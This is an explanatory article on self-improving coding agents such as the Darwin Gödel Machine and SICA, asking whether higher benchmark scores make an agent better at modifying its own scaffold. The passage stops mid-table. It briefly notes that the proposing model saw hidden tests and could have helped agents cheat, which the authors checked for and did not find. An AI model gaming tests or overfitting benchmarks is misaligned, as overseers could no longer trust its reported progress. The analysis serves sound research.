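# Does better coding make an AI agent better at improving itself?

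## How coding agents rewrite their own code

A self-improving coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and can also rewrite its own source code. Researchers run the agent in a loop. The agent edits its code, researchers test the edited version on a set of programming tasks, and the scores help decide which version makes the next edit. The researchers expect gains to build on one another, because an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing its own code.

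### Models, scaffolds and agents

Every such agent is built around a foundation model, such as Claude or a GPT model. This is a large neural network trained on vast amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. By itself, the model keeps nothing from one call to the next and cannot open a file or run a command. The software around it, called the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), handles memory, files and commands. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the foundation model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. They divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and the control logic that routes work between them.

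The scaffold Σ is ordinary text and code, so a program that can edit files can edit its own scaffold. Changing the weights θ takes a training run, which is slower, more expensive and harder to undo, so nearly all the self-improving coding agents of 2025 and 2026 keep the weights fixed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes this restriction in its definition of a coding agent as a single system, made up of a code repository and one or more frozen foundation models, that can read, write and execute code.

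### The two benchmarks

A loop of this kind needs a score, and most of the experiments take theirs from one of two public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent receives the text of the report and the project's code from before the fix, and it must edit the files. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, checked usernames against a pattern ending in `$`, which also matches just before a final line break, so it accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The correct fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places, and most of the work is finding them in a large codebase.

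The scaffold greatly affects how many of these tasks a model can solve. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set from the same source, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. An agent that can change only its scaffold therefore has a lot of room to improve.

OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. The frontier models that OpenAI examined had also seen some of the answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the username fix when given only the task's identification number. Memorised answers distort a comparison between two models more than a comparison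 between two scaffolds around one frozen model, because both scaffolds draw on the same memory. Even so, a score on this benchmark is a rougher measure of programming ability than it seemed when researchers built the first of these loops.

The other benchmark, Polyglot, comes from Aider (2024), an open-source coding assistant. Its developers had seven language models attempt all 697 exercises that the teaching site Exercism offers in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and kept the 225 that three or fewer of the models solved. In one exercise, *Dominoes*, the model must write a program that arranges a set of dominoes in a closed chain. Given the stones 2-1, 2-3 and 1-3, the program might return 1-2, 2-3, 3-1, where neighbouring halves match and the last number equals the first. Such a task mostly involves writing one file from scratch, with little searching through other people's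 code. On the public leaderboard, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model that fails sees the test results and gets another try. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and showed no test results, so their scores can't be compared with the leaderboard's.

### From proof to testing

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models, and its most exacting version asked for more than a test score. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worth making. The machine starts with a program for dealing with its environment, a procedure that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, what the machine may assume about its environment, the initial program itself, and a utility function u, for instance the total reward the machine can expect over the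 rest of its life. The proof searcher works through pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof until it proves a statement of this form:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep running the present program)

The machine then makes the switch, which may replace any part of its code, the proof searcher included.

A rewrite satisfies this inequality only if adopting it now is better than waiting. Keeping the present program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of every better rewrite that the search might find later. Because u covers the machine's whole future, the proof also accounts for the later rewrites that this one leads to. This is Schmidhuber's answer to readers who worry that a first change, good in itself, might damage the machine's ability to make the next one.

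The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and a machine with limited time will also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find. Agents built on language models face a more basic obstacle, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a network with billions of weights responds to a changed prompt. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that helps an agent in one setup and confuses it in another, depending on how its model was trained. Proving that the tool helps would require such axioms. It is easier to run the changed agent on some tasks and count its successes.

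In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and collaborators had already judged self-modifications by experience. Their "success-story algorithm" from time to time undid self-modifications that had not been followed by faster growth in reward. This check accounted for long-run effects, including those of later modifications that an earlier one had made possible. A benchmark score is narrower because it measures how many programming tasks the new version solves and does not directly measure how good the versions it goes on to write will be.

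### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses benchmark tests in place of the proofs in Schmidhuber's design. It starts from one deliberately simple agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from October 2024. The agent has one tool that runs shell commands and another that views or overwrites whole files. The DGM adds new versions to an archive, from which it draws the next agent to modify. Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%.

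An iteration begins with the choice of a parent, the agent that will modify itself. Each agent in the archive gets a weight that depends on its benchmark score α, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and on the number n of its existing children that can still edit code:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of being chosen as the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Among agents with no children, one that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth of them has a weight of about 0.047, so the DGM picks the weaker agent roughly a tenth as often. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight has dropped to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be picked. The rule strongly favours high scorers, but an agent's chance falls as it gains working children, and only an agent with a perfect score has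 no chance of being picked.

The DGM then gives another model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's attempted fix, the hidden tests and their results. It uses a fixed prompt to request one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, useful in any repository and written like an issue a software engineer might receive. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, its proposal could help the agent cheat by including the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this.

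The parent then receives the issue as a task and edits a copy of its own code to produce the child. This setup affects what the DGM can reveal about self-modification, because o1, which stays the same throughout the run, decides what to change. The parent carries out a written specification in an existing codebase, which is very close to what a SWE-bench task demands. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why the agent could not do the diagnosis as well; they used o1 because they found it the best reasoner available at the time. In the Polyglot runs, the agents use o3-mini to solve benchmark tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify themselves, so the score measures how well a scaffold works with one model, while the editing depends on how well the same scaffold works with another.

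The DGM first tests each child on 10 tasks and discards it if it doesn't run or can no longer edit a codebase. On SWE-bench, it then tests the remaining children on 50 more tasks. If a child solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive, the DGM tests it on another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot there are only two stages, with 10 tasks and then 50 more.

Agents are tested in stages to save money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and that a complete run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Using fewer tasks makes the scores less precise. If the tasks are treated as independent draws, a score of 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points, and a score of 50% on 200 tasks has one of about three and a half. Many differences between a parent's score and its child's are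 smaller than these errors. The tasks are also less varied than the full benchmark. All 200 come from three of its 12 projects, and 153 of them come from Django.

Finally, the child enters the archive with its score, even if it does not beat its parent or any other agent. Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep weak but working versions because a change that lowers the score now may lead to a better agent several generations later.

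In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the agent can change anything in its own repository, including its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps in a task. It cannot change its foundation model's weights, the formula for choosing parents, the code that maintains the archive or the tests. In the system's code, `DGM_outer.py` runs the loop, while `coding_agent.py` and a folder of tools make up the agent. Later systems have replaced some of the fixed parts or made them editable. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses estimates of how well an agent's descendants will do to guide how its archive grows. HyperAgents makes the modifying procedure itself part of the editable program, according to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026).

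### Building on the best agent so far

A month before the DGM appeared, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) introduced a simpler loop called SICA. Like the DGM, SICA keeps an archive of versions and their results, but at each iteration it picks the best agent so far, rather than drawing one at random, and has it edit its own code. This agent, called the modifier, looks through the archive, thinks of an improvement and implements it, which takes up to about an hour. The modifier therefore has to come up with ideas as well as implement them, whereas the DGM's parent gets its ideas from o1.

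"Best" has a particular meaning here. Robeyns and colleagues rank agents by a utility that gives half its weight to the benchmark score, a quarter to low cost and a quarter to speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

The penalties for cost and time stop growing at $10 and 300 seconds per problem, and an agent that runs out of time on a problem loses half its utility for that problem. Suppose one agent solves 50% of its problems at $2 and 120 seconds each, and another solves 60% at $5 and 240 seconds. Their utilities are 0.60 and about 0.48, so SICA chooses the first agent to make the next modification, even though it solves fewer problems. Speed and low cost may well make an agent better at modifying code, but that is a further guess, added to the guess that coding ability does.

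In the main run, which lasted 15 iterations and cost about $7,000, the score on a fixed set of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% at iteration 9, 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. SICA can recover from a bad version because it starts the next edit from the best version so far. Robeyns and colleagues also note that a five-minute limit lowered the early scores, so part of the gain came from faster file editing and would be smaller under a looser limit.

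Robeyns and colleagues, who always built on the best agent so far, found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, which were often variations on them. A poor start, such as a fixation on caching open files, tended to lower the quality of what followed. Zhang and colleagues class this approach as hill-climbing, which can get stuck on a solution that is better than its close variants but not the best overall. The DGM's archive is meant to avoid that.

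### The assumption both loops share

Both systems use performance on set tasks to decide which agent does the modifying, though their rules differ. Coding skill is how well an agent solves programming tasks set by others, and a benchmark score estimates it. Self-modification skill is how much an agent's changes to an agent's scaffold improve the resulting agent. Below, "coupling" means the degree to which a rise in coding skill brings a rise in self-modification skill.

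Robeyns and colleagues write that better coding may help in later improvement steps, "hopefully compounding". Zhang and colleagues call it a "key assumption" that a higher benchmark score indicates "better coding capabilities, and hence better ability to self-modify and self-improve", and they return to this assumption in the paper's limitations. Elsewhere in the paper, they state without qualification that improvement on the benchmark tasks "directly reflects an increase in self-improvement ability".

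The sentence with "hence" relies on two inferences. The first is that a higher score means better coding skill. OpenAI's audit weakens this inference, because faulty tests and remembered answers make the score a less reliable measure of ability. The second is that better coding skill means better self-modification skill, and neither loop tests this at any step. The DGM measures how well each child solves programming tasks. It counts a parent's working children, but only to spread its choice of parents, and it never scores a parent on how good those children are.

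Measuring how closely coding skill is coupled to skill at improving agents requires agents of different coding ability to modify the same agent. Suppose one agent solves 30% of a benchmark and another solves 50%, and each makes twenty separate attempts to modify the same third agent. The two skills are coupled over that range if the stronger programmer's versions score clearly higher on average, with a larger gap meaning tighter coupling, and not coupled if the averages are about equal. This shared starting point separates the quality of the edits from the quality of the code being edited. In the DGM and in SICA, every agent edits its own code, so a strong parent's child inherits a strong scaffold and may score well only for that reason.

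## The argument that better coding means better self-modification

The argument behind the DGM and SICA is that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding skill, and that better coding skill makes an agent better at modifying itself, since an agent that changes itself is changing code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that both systems rely on this argument, "explicitly or implicitly". Either step can fail independently. An agent might score well because its model has seen the answers, or it might be excellent at fixing bugs but unable to tell which part of its own scaffold is limiting its performance.

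### The argument at its strongest

Zhang and colleagues chose coding as the DGM's domain so that the tasks used to score agents would require the same skills as self-improvement. In earlier self-improving systems, they write, this was not always the case. They define self-improvement as a coding task, in which an agent modifies the design of its own components, and they score agents on coding tasks too.

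The same program then does both jobs with the same tools. The agent fixes Django by opening files, looking for the relevant lines, editing them and running tests, and it changes itself the same way in the repository that holds its own code. A weak tool makes it worse at both jobs. For example, the DGM's starting agent has to overwrite whole files, and a model that must copy hundreds of lines to change one can easily damage the others. A more precise editing tool should reduce mistakes both in Django and in the agent's next modification of itself.

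Coding skill and self-modification are certainly linked at the bottom of the scale, since an agent that can no longer edit files solves no tasks and produces no working children. Among more capable agents, the argument holds even if the two skills differ, as long as scores vary mainly because of abilities that both jobs use, such as reading unfamiliar code, keeping track of how files depend on one another, and testing a change before handing it in. One strong coder that produces weak children doesn't refute the argument, because a loop that picks its modifiers by score can gain even if better coders are only somewhat more likely to produce good children. Using the score also requires no extra measurement, because researchers already have to measure coding skill to know which agent to keep at the end.

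### From benchmark score to coding skill

Scores in these experiments do reflect coding skill, but the headline numbers overstate it. In the DGM's Polyglot run, the best agent solved 38.0% of the tasks used during the search, against 14.0% for the starting agent. When Zhang and colleagues tested both on the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. Some shrinkage is normal when a search keeps the top scorer out of many noisy measurements, because the top score is usually partly luck. The rest may come from changes that particularly suit the tasks used in the search.

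The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) provides a cleaner check because it includes a test on tasks that played no part in the search. Its longest run raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then gave the first and the best agent the 207 tasks of SWE-bench Lite that do not also appear in Verified. The first agent solved 72 (34.8%) and the best solved 83 (40.1%). If the results are treated as independent draws, the difference of 5.3 points has a standard error of nearly five, so this test alone can't rule out chance. Still, the gain was about two thirds as large as on Verified, similar to the result of the DGM's Polyglot run. Wang and colleagues caution that a higher place on the leaderboard need not mean better general coding, since agents designed by people and by machines may both overfit to the benchmark.

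When an agent's score on coding tests rises, its coding skill usually rises too, but by less, provided that the agent has not learned to game the tests. The link from coding skill to self-modification skill is more doubtful.

### What changing an agent involves

To improve an agent, someone has to read records of its failures, work out what caused them, choose a change worth making, write it without breaking the agent, and check whether it helped. A SWE-bench task involves some of these steps more than others, and in the DGM the agent itself does only one of them.

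| Step | In a SWE-bench task | In changing an agent | Who does it in the DGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the failures | A user has already written a report | The evidence is a long log of the agent's attempt | o1 |
| Diagnose the cause | Find the faulty code | Decide whether the scaffold, the model or the task is to blame | o1 |
| Choose a change | The report describes the behaviour wanted | Any prompt, tool or workflow may change | o1 |
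| Implement it | Edit the project and keep its other tests passing | Edit the scaffold so that the child still runs and can still edit code | The parent |
| Judge the result | Hidden tests give a pass or a fail | Run the child on many tasks and compare noisy scores | The fixed test procedure |

Both tasks involve diagnosis, but of different things. A bug in Django is a fault in the code, and a programmer can usually reproduce it and trace it to a line. An agent can fail even when its scaffold has no bugs, for example when the model badly uses an editing tool that works as coded. To see that the tool is the problem, a modifier needs some idea of how a language model would behave with a different tool, and fixing Django gives no practice in this. Chance also makes an agent's failures harder to diagnose. Zhang and colleagues run every model at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its output vary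 between attempts, so a single failure may be bad luck that calls for no change.

The tasks differ most in how a change is chosen. Whoever filed a bug report has already decided that the bug is worth fixing, so the agent only has to decide how to fix it. An agent modifying itself has to guess which of many possible changes would help on tasks it has not seen.

Judging whether a self-modification worked takes some of the same skills as coding. A good SWE-bench agent writes and runs its own tests before submitting a fix, and the same habit catches crashes in a new scaffold. But these tests don't show whether the new scaffold solves more tasks. Measuring that requires running the modified agent on dozens of tasks and allowing for an error of several percentage points.

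Implementing a change to the DGM's agent takes many of the same skills as implementing a fix in a SWE-bench task, but the emphasis differs. Much of the work in a SWE-bench task is finding the right place in a large codebase. The DGM's agent is small, with one main file and a folder of tools, so searching matters less, while knowing how models call tools matters more. For example, the prompt in the Polyglot runs includes a warning against misplacing a field in a tool's description or using an argument such as `minItems`. A programmer who fixes bugs in Django may never need to know these rules.

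### Two tasks side by side

In the Django task about usernames that end in a line break, nobody disputes what the correct behaviour is. The agent only has to find and correct the two faulty patterns, and hidden tests determine whether the fix works.

Zhang and colleagues print in full two of the DGM's attempts to give its agent a better editing tool, from agents 6 and 24 in the SWE-bench run. Both address the same weakness in the existing tool, which could only overwrite whole files.

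The proposal that matches agent 24 precisely describes a command that replaces an exact piece of text in a file with another, and writes nothing if the text is missing or occurs more than once. The parent implemented this in about twenty lines, which count the occurrences and return an error unless there is exactly one. With these instructions, the parent's task was much like an easy one from SWE-bench.

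The proposal that matches agent 6 is a looser one for editing by lines or by "tokens", with safeguards for the surrounding code. (The two proposals seem to have swapped headings in the paper's appendix, since each agent's code fits the text printed for the other.) The parent kept the old command and added new modes to it. The token mode replaces every occurrence of a piece of text, so using it to change one `42` to `100` changes all of them. The safeguard rejects an edit if the first or last three lines of the file change too much, which blocks some legitimate edits, such as those to the opening lines of a short script.

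Agent 24 solved 40.5% of its tasks and agent 6 solved 23.3%. The comparison isn't clean, because agent 24 built on an editor that could already display selected lines of a file, while agent 6 started from the original editor. A more careful programmer might also have seen the danger in replacing every occurrence. But both parents built roughly what the proposal asked for, and some of the gap probably arose before either wrote any code, in the decision about how an editing tool for a language model should behave. SWE-bench has no step like this decision.

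### Who writes the proposal

The DGM paper gives two accounts of who makes that decision. In the main description of the method, each parent "analyzes its own benchmark evaluation logs, proposes the next feature to implement", and then implements it. On this account, the agent would do four of the five steps itself. In the appendix that prints the prompts, o1 does the analysis and proposes the feature instead.

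According to the appendix, o1's reply in the experiments has five parts: a summary of the log, a list of possible improvements, one improvement chosen from that list, a suggestion for implementing it, and the issue that the parent receives. So o1 reads the log, makes the diagnosis and chooses the improvement, all in one reply. A separate appendix on model settings lists one model for self-modification and one for evaluation, but none for diagnosis, so a reader who consults only that table could easily conclude that the parent's own model does the diagnosis.

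In the DGM paper's pseudocode, a parent modifies itself in a single operation. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes the same system with two operations. A handcrafted function produces an instruction, and the parent then modifies itself according to that instruction. *Hyperagents* states that the agents cannot change this function.

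Only the material that o1 examines changes in this step during a run. A parent affects the proposal through its code and its failures, not through its own skill at diagnosis.

People also supplied some of the knowledge about designing agents. The fixed prompts include advice to make tools general enough for any repository, let the model decide when to use a tool because it chooses well by itself, avoid loops that might never end, and check what a helper function does before calling it. An agent improving itself without help would have to discover such rules or already know them.

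This division of labour limits how much better coding can help. Suppose that a modification succeeds only if the proposal is good and the parent implements it correctly:

P(useful child) = P(good proposal) × P(correct implementation)

The parent's coding skill affects only the second factor. If o1 produced a good proposal 30% of the time, and better coding raised the rate of correct implementation from 60% to 90%, the share of useful children would rise from 18% to 27%. Even perfect coding would raise it only to 30%. These percentages are invented, but any fixed source of proposals limits the share in this way.

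In the DGM, the link from coding to self-modification is believable because the designers left the agent only the part of the work that most resembles a SWE-bench task. In SICA, the agent that makes the change also thinks of it, so the benchmark score also has to be a proxy for skill at diagnosing problems and choosing improvements, which SWE-bench tests much less.

### The objection from *Hyperagents*

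*Hyperagents* treats the fixed instructions as a bottleneck because, however good the agents become, they can improve only in directions that the handcrafted step points out. The paper shares its first author, Jenny Zhang, and one of its senior authors, Jeff Clune, with the DGM paper.

They also object to what they call a "limiting assumption", that solving the evaluation tasks takes the same skills as self-reflection and self-modification. They consider this unlikely outside coding and give the example of poetry. If researchers scored agents on their poems, an agent that learned to write better poems would not necessarily become better at modifying its own code. The loop would still pick the agents that wrote the best poems to do the modifying, though they might be no better at it than the others.

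To use the DGM outside coding, Zhang and colleagues had to add a separate agent for the new task, while the coding agent kept making the modifications. The original system had a median test score of 0.0 both at predicting whether conferences accepted research papers and at designing reward functions for a simulated robot. After the researchers rewrote the instruction prompt by hand for these domains, the medians were 0.590 and 0.348.

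These results show how much can depend on the step that the agents don't perform, but they are weaker evidence about coupling. The original prompt refers to a GitHub issue and hidden tests, which don't exist in paper review, so a collapse was to be expected. The starting agent also scored 0.0 on paper review simply because its answers were in the wrong format, and part of any later gain came from fixing the format.

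Zhang and colleagues keep the assumption for coding itself. They write that because evaluation and self-modification are both coding tasks there, better evaluation results "directly reflect" an agent's capacity to produce effective modifications. This claim is too strong, because in the same passage they say self-improvement requires analysing failures, proposing effective improvements and implementing them. Implementation is coding, but analysing an agent's failures does not become a coding task just because the agent writes code, just as coaching a chess player is not playing chess. Coding shares far more with self-modification than poetry does, but the overlap is still partial, and only experiments can show how large it is.

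A defender of the argument could reply that a model that writes better code may also read logs better and make better proposals, because all three depend on how well it reasons. That could well be true when researchers replace one model with a stronger one. But the model never changes inside a DGM run, so every difference between agents comes from the scaffold. Adding a more precise editing tool to the scaffold does not make the model reason any better about why an agent failed.

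### When the solver and the modifier run on different models

The argument also relies on the assumption that the agent with the high score does the modifying. In many runs this is only partly true, because the solver (the agent that does the benchmark tasks) and the modifier share a scaffold but run on different models.

| Run | Model of the modifier | Model of the solver |
|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) |
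| DGM on Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | o3-mini |
| HGM on SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
| HGM on Polyglot | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |

Using a cheap model as the solver saves a lot of money because a loop tests each modification on dozens of tasks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost about $5. They also wanted faster iterations and had to avoid Claude's rate limits. Wang and colleagues also chose their pairs of models to save money, and used the same pairs when they ran the DGM and SICA for comparison.

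One line of code in the DGM's Polyglot agent selects an OpenAI model by default and Claude when a flag called `self_improve` is on. Since o1 writes the proposals, three models take part in each modification. "Self-modification" is a loose name for this, because Claude is adapting a scaffold to how o3-mini behaves.

The notation for an agent as a pair of weights θ and scaffold Σ makes the gap plain. The benchmark measures the first of these quantities, and the loop needs the second:

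coding score = S(θ_solver, Σ)

self-modification skill = M(θ_modifier, Σ)

During a run, both models' weights stay fixed and only the scaffold, Σ, changes. A higher score is therefore a sign of a better modifier only if the same change also helps the modifier, which is a different model doing a different task. Repairing a faulty editing tool probably helps both models. A reminder that keeps a small model from stopping too early may raise the score without helping a larger model that never stops early. A better way of keeping long files in view might help the modifier but leave the score unchanged, because most Polyglot exercises are short.

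In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues tested how far the scaffold's gains carry over to another model. They took the best scaffold from the Polyglot run, which had raised the solver's model, o3-mini, from 14.2% to 30.7%, and ran it with the modifier's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude scored 33.3%, against 32.0% with the starting scaffold, a difference well within the error of the test. So the changes that doubled the solver's score barely improved the modifier's model at coding, at least on this benchmark. If coding skill is what makes a good modifier, the last modifiers in that run were hardly better than the first, despite the rising scores.

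Scaffold gains sometimes carry over to other models. The best scaffold from the SWE-bench run, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both modifier and solver, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but o3-mini's only from 23.0% to 33.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about four times as many points from the same changes, so we can't infer the gain for a modifier from the gain for a solver.

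Wang and colleagues used HGM to evolve a scaffold with GPT-5-mini as the solver, then ran it on GPT-5, the model they used for modification in their comparison with the DGM and SICA. The scaffold solved 47.8% of the unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks, about as many as the best human-designed agent. This shows that it works well with the larger model. But they do not report the starting scaffold's score with GPT-5, so the result doesn't show how much of the evolved scaffold's quality came from the evolution.

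A score obtained with a different model is still some evidence about the modifier. It shows that the scaffold runs, its tools write files correctly and its loop ends, all of which any model needs. Beyond that, the score is better evidence about the modification just made than about the next one. When a child scores higher than its parent, the parent either made a helpful change or was lucky. The gain is therefore a very noisy measure of the parent's skill at self-modification, and it remains valid whichever model the solver uses. The DGM's selection rule instead uses the score to predict how well the child will modify itself.

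## What the Darwin Gödel Machine's own experiments show

Two groups of experiments by Zhang and colleagues bear on the DGM's assumption, although they never scored a parent agent on how good its children were. Transfer tests indicate how far a higher score reflects general coding skill. A second version of the search, in which the starting agent makes every modification, indicates how much the search gains when the agents making the modifications can change.

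### The main runs

Over 80 iterations, the DGM's best SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In the Polyglot run, the starting agent solved 14.0% of the tasks used in the search, and the best agent solved 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2% and the best agent solved 30.7%. OpenHands solved 51.0% of the DGM's 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model. It was the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench results the benchmark's team had reproduced by April 2025.

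The DGM's experiments date from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used. The starting agent in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, already solved 50.8% of 60 Polyglot tasks, and the search raised that to 93.2%. The DGM's experiments are still useful because Zhang and colleagues ran several versions of one search with the same models.

Keeping the best of many noisy scores produces some apparent progress even when no modification helps. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) that if 100 agents are equally good, the highest score will exceed the starting agent's by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise on average. He reanalysed the DGM's public logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) and estimated that the noise from retesting an agent on the same SWE-bench tasks is about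 2.3 points or less. Luck of this kind would therefore explain at most about 6 points of the 30-point gain.

### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also tested the best scaffolds with other models and on the benchmark that had played no part in their evolution.

| Scaffold evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
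| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |

The first two tests show that the gains did not depend on one model's quirks, but they used the same 200 tasks that guided the search, so the gains may not extend to new tasks. With the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had solved 20.0% of the tasks. This suggests that the starting scaffold limited the newer model, and that much of its 40-point gain came from removing that limit.

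The strongest evidence of general coding skill is that the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench doubled o3-mini's score on Polyglot, although neither Polyglot nor o3-mini was used to select that scaffold. Its score was within two points of that of the scaffold evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot scaffold raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points, about one standard error if both scores come from 200 tasks. Polyglot consists mostly of single-file exercises, so selecting scaffolds on it may do little to improve how they navigate existing code.

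Zhang and colleagues also cite the two small Claude gains on Polyglot as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but each gain is only about three extra tasks out of 225. Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent evolved only on Python exercises did somewhat worse in the other languages than one evolved on all the languages, but far better than the starting agent.

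A higher score in the DGM thus usually reflects better coding that carries over to tasks and models not used in the search, though the size of the improvement varies widely. No evolved scaffold had to modify an agent in these tests, so they do not test the second inference, from coding skill to self-modification skill.

### The same search with a fixed modifier

The comparison that bears most on the second inference changes one line of the DGM's algorithm. The starting agent g₀, rather than the parent p, edits the copy of the parent's code:

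DGM: child = p.modify(p)

Fixed modifier: child = g₀.modify(p)

The archive, the formula for choosing parents, the tests and the 80 iterations are the same in both versions. Children inherit their parent's code, so improvements can accumulate in either one. But only the DGM lets an improved scaffold also help make the next modification.

Zhang and colleagues report final scores for this version and for two others that change how the search picks a parent:

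| Version | Who modifies | Which agent becomes the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | The parent | A weighted draw from the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed modifier | The starting agent | A weighted draw from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | The parent | The best scorer so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The parent | The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

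With the starting agent fixed as the modifier, the best score rose in the early iterations and then levelled off, while the DGM's best score kept rising. We would expect this pattern if coding skill helps with modification. Both versions begin with the same modifier, so they should do about equally well at first. Their scores should separate later, when most of the DGM's modifiers are better coders than the starting agent. If the choice of modifier made no difference, both searches should end at about the same score. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the comparison for hyperagents.

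### Other explanations for the gap

The SWE-bench comparison used one run of each version. If both final scores come from 200 tasks, the 11-point gap has a standard error of about five points. On Polyglot, the gap is five tasks out of 50.

These errors include only the uncertainty from testing the final agents, but a second search would also have taken a different path. *RRSI* (2026), which evolves scaffolds with a different method, separates the two kinds of uncertainty by repeating the whole search from the same starting point. The final scores of its two runs differed by no more than 1.8 points on any of nine test sets. That is encouraging, but the DGM's runs may vary more.

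Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM three times on Polyglot. The mean score was 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which fits final scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. All three runs beat the fixed modifier's 28.0% by more than they differed from one another, so a lucky DGM run probably doesn't explain the gap. It is harder to rule out an unlucky run of the fixed modifier, because they report only one. If the two versions were equally good, that run would still score lowest of the four a quarter of the time.

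*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) urges researchers to report statistics over several runs. Few do so. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that only 20 had run the full loop at least twice and checked the results outside the search.

A fixed-modifier run on SWE-bench cost about $10,000, less than half as much as a DGM run, probably in part because the DGM produced more agents that went on to the longer tests. The budget for one DGM run would therefore have covered two fixed-modifier runs. Since the curve had flattened, a longer run might have gained little, but a fresh one could have found a better line of agents.

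Chen and colleagues also point to a problem that more runs of the same kind would not fix. After a few iterations, the two versions are modifying different agents, and some agents are easier to improve than others. Suppose any modifier can raise agent A's score by 10 points and agent B's by 80. A modifier that works on B will look far better than one that works on A, even if the two modifiers are equally skilled and the agents start with equal scores.

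Something like this may have happened in the DGM's SWE-bench run, where many later agents descended from agent 24, the one with the exact text-replacement command. Given o1's precise proposal, the starting agent might well have written that command too. An early improvement like this can help every agent that inherits it. The comparison shows whether a search does better when its modifiers can change, not whether a later modifier would beat the starting agent at improving the same parent.

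### More working children

He's reanalysis examines where the DGM's advantage came from. In the SWE-bench run, self-modifications changed the score by an average of +1.1 points over 39 children, compared with −0.7 points over 24 children for the fixed modifier. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about seven points, so the 1.8-point difference is no larger than its standard error. The higher-scoring parents in the DGM run also did not make measurably better modifications.

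The clear difference lies in how many children worked at all:

| Share of attempts that produced a working agent | Parent modifies itself | Fixed modifier |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, whole run | 49% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, first half | 43% | 42% |
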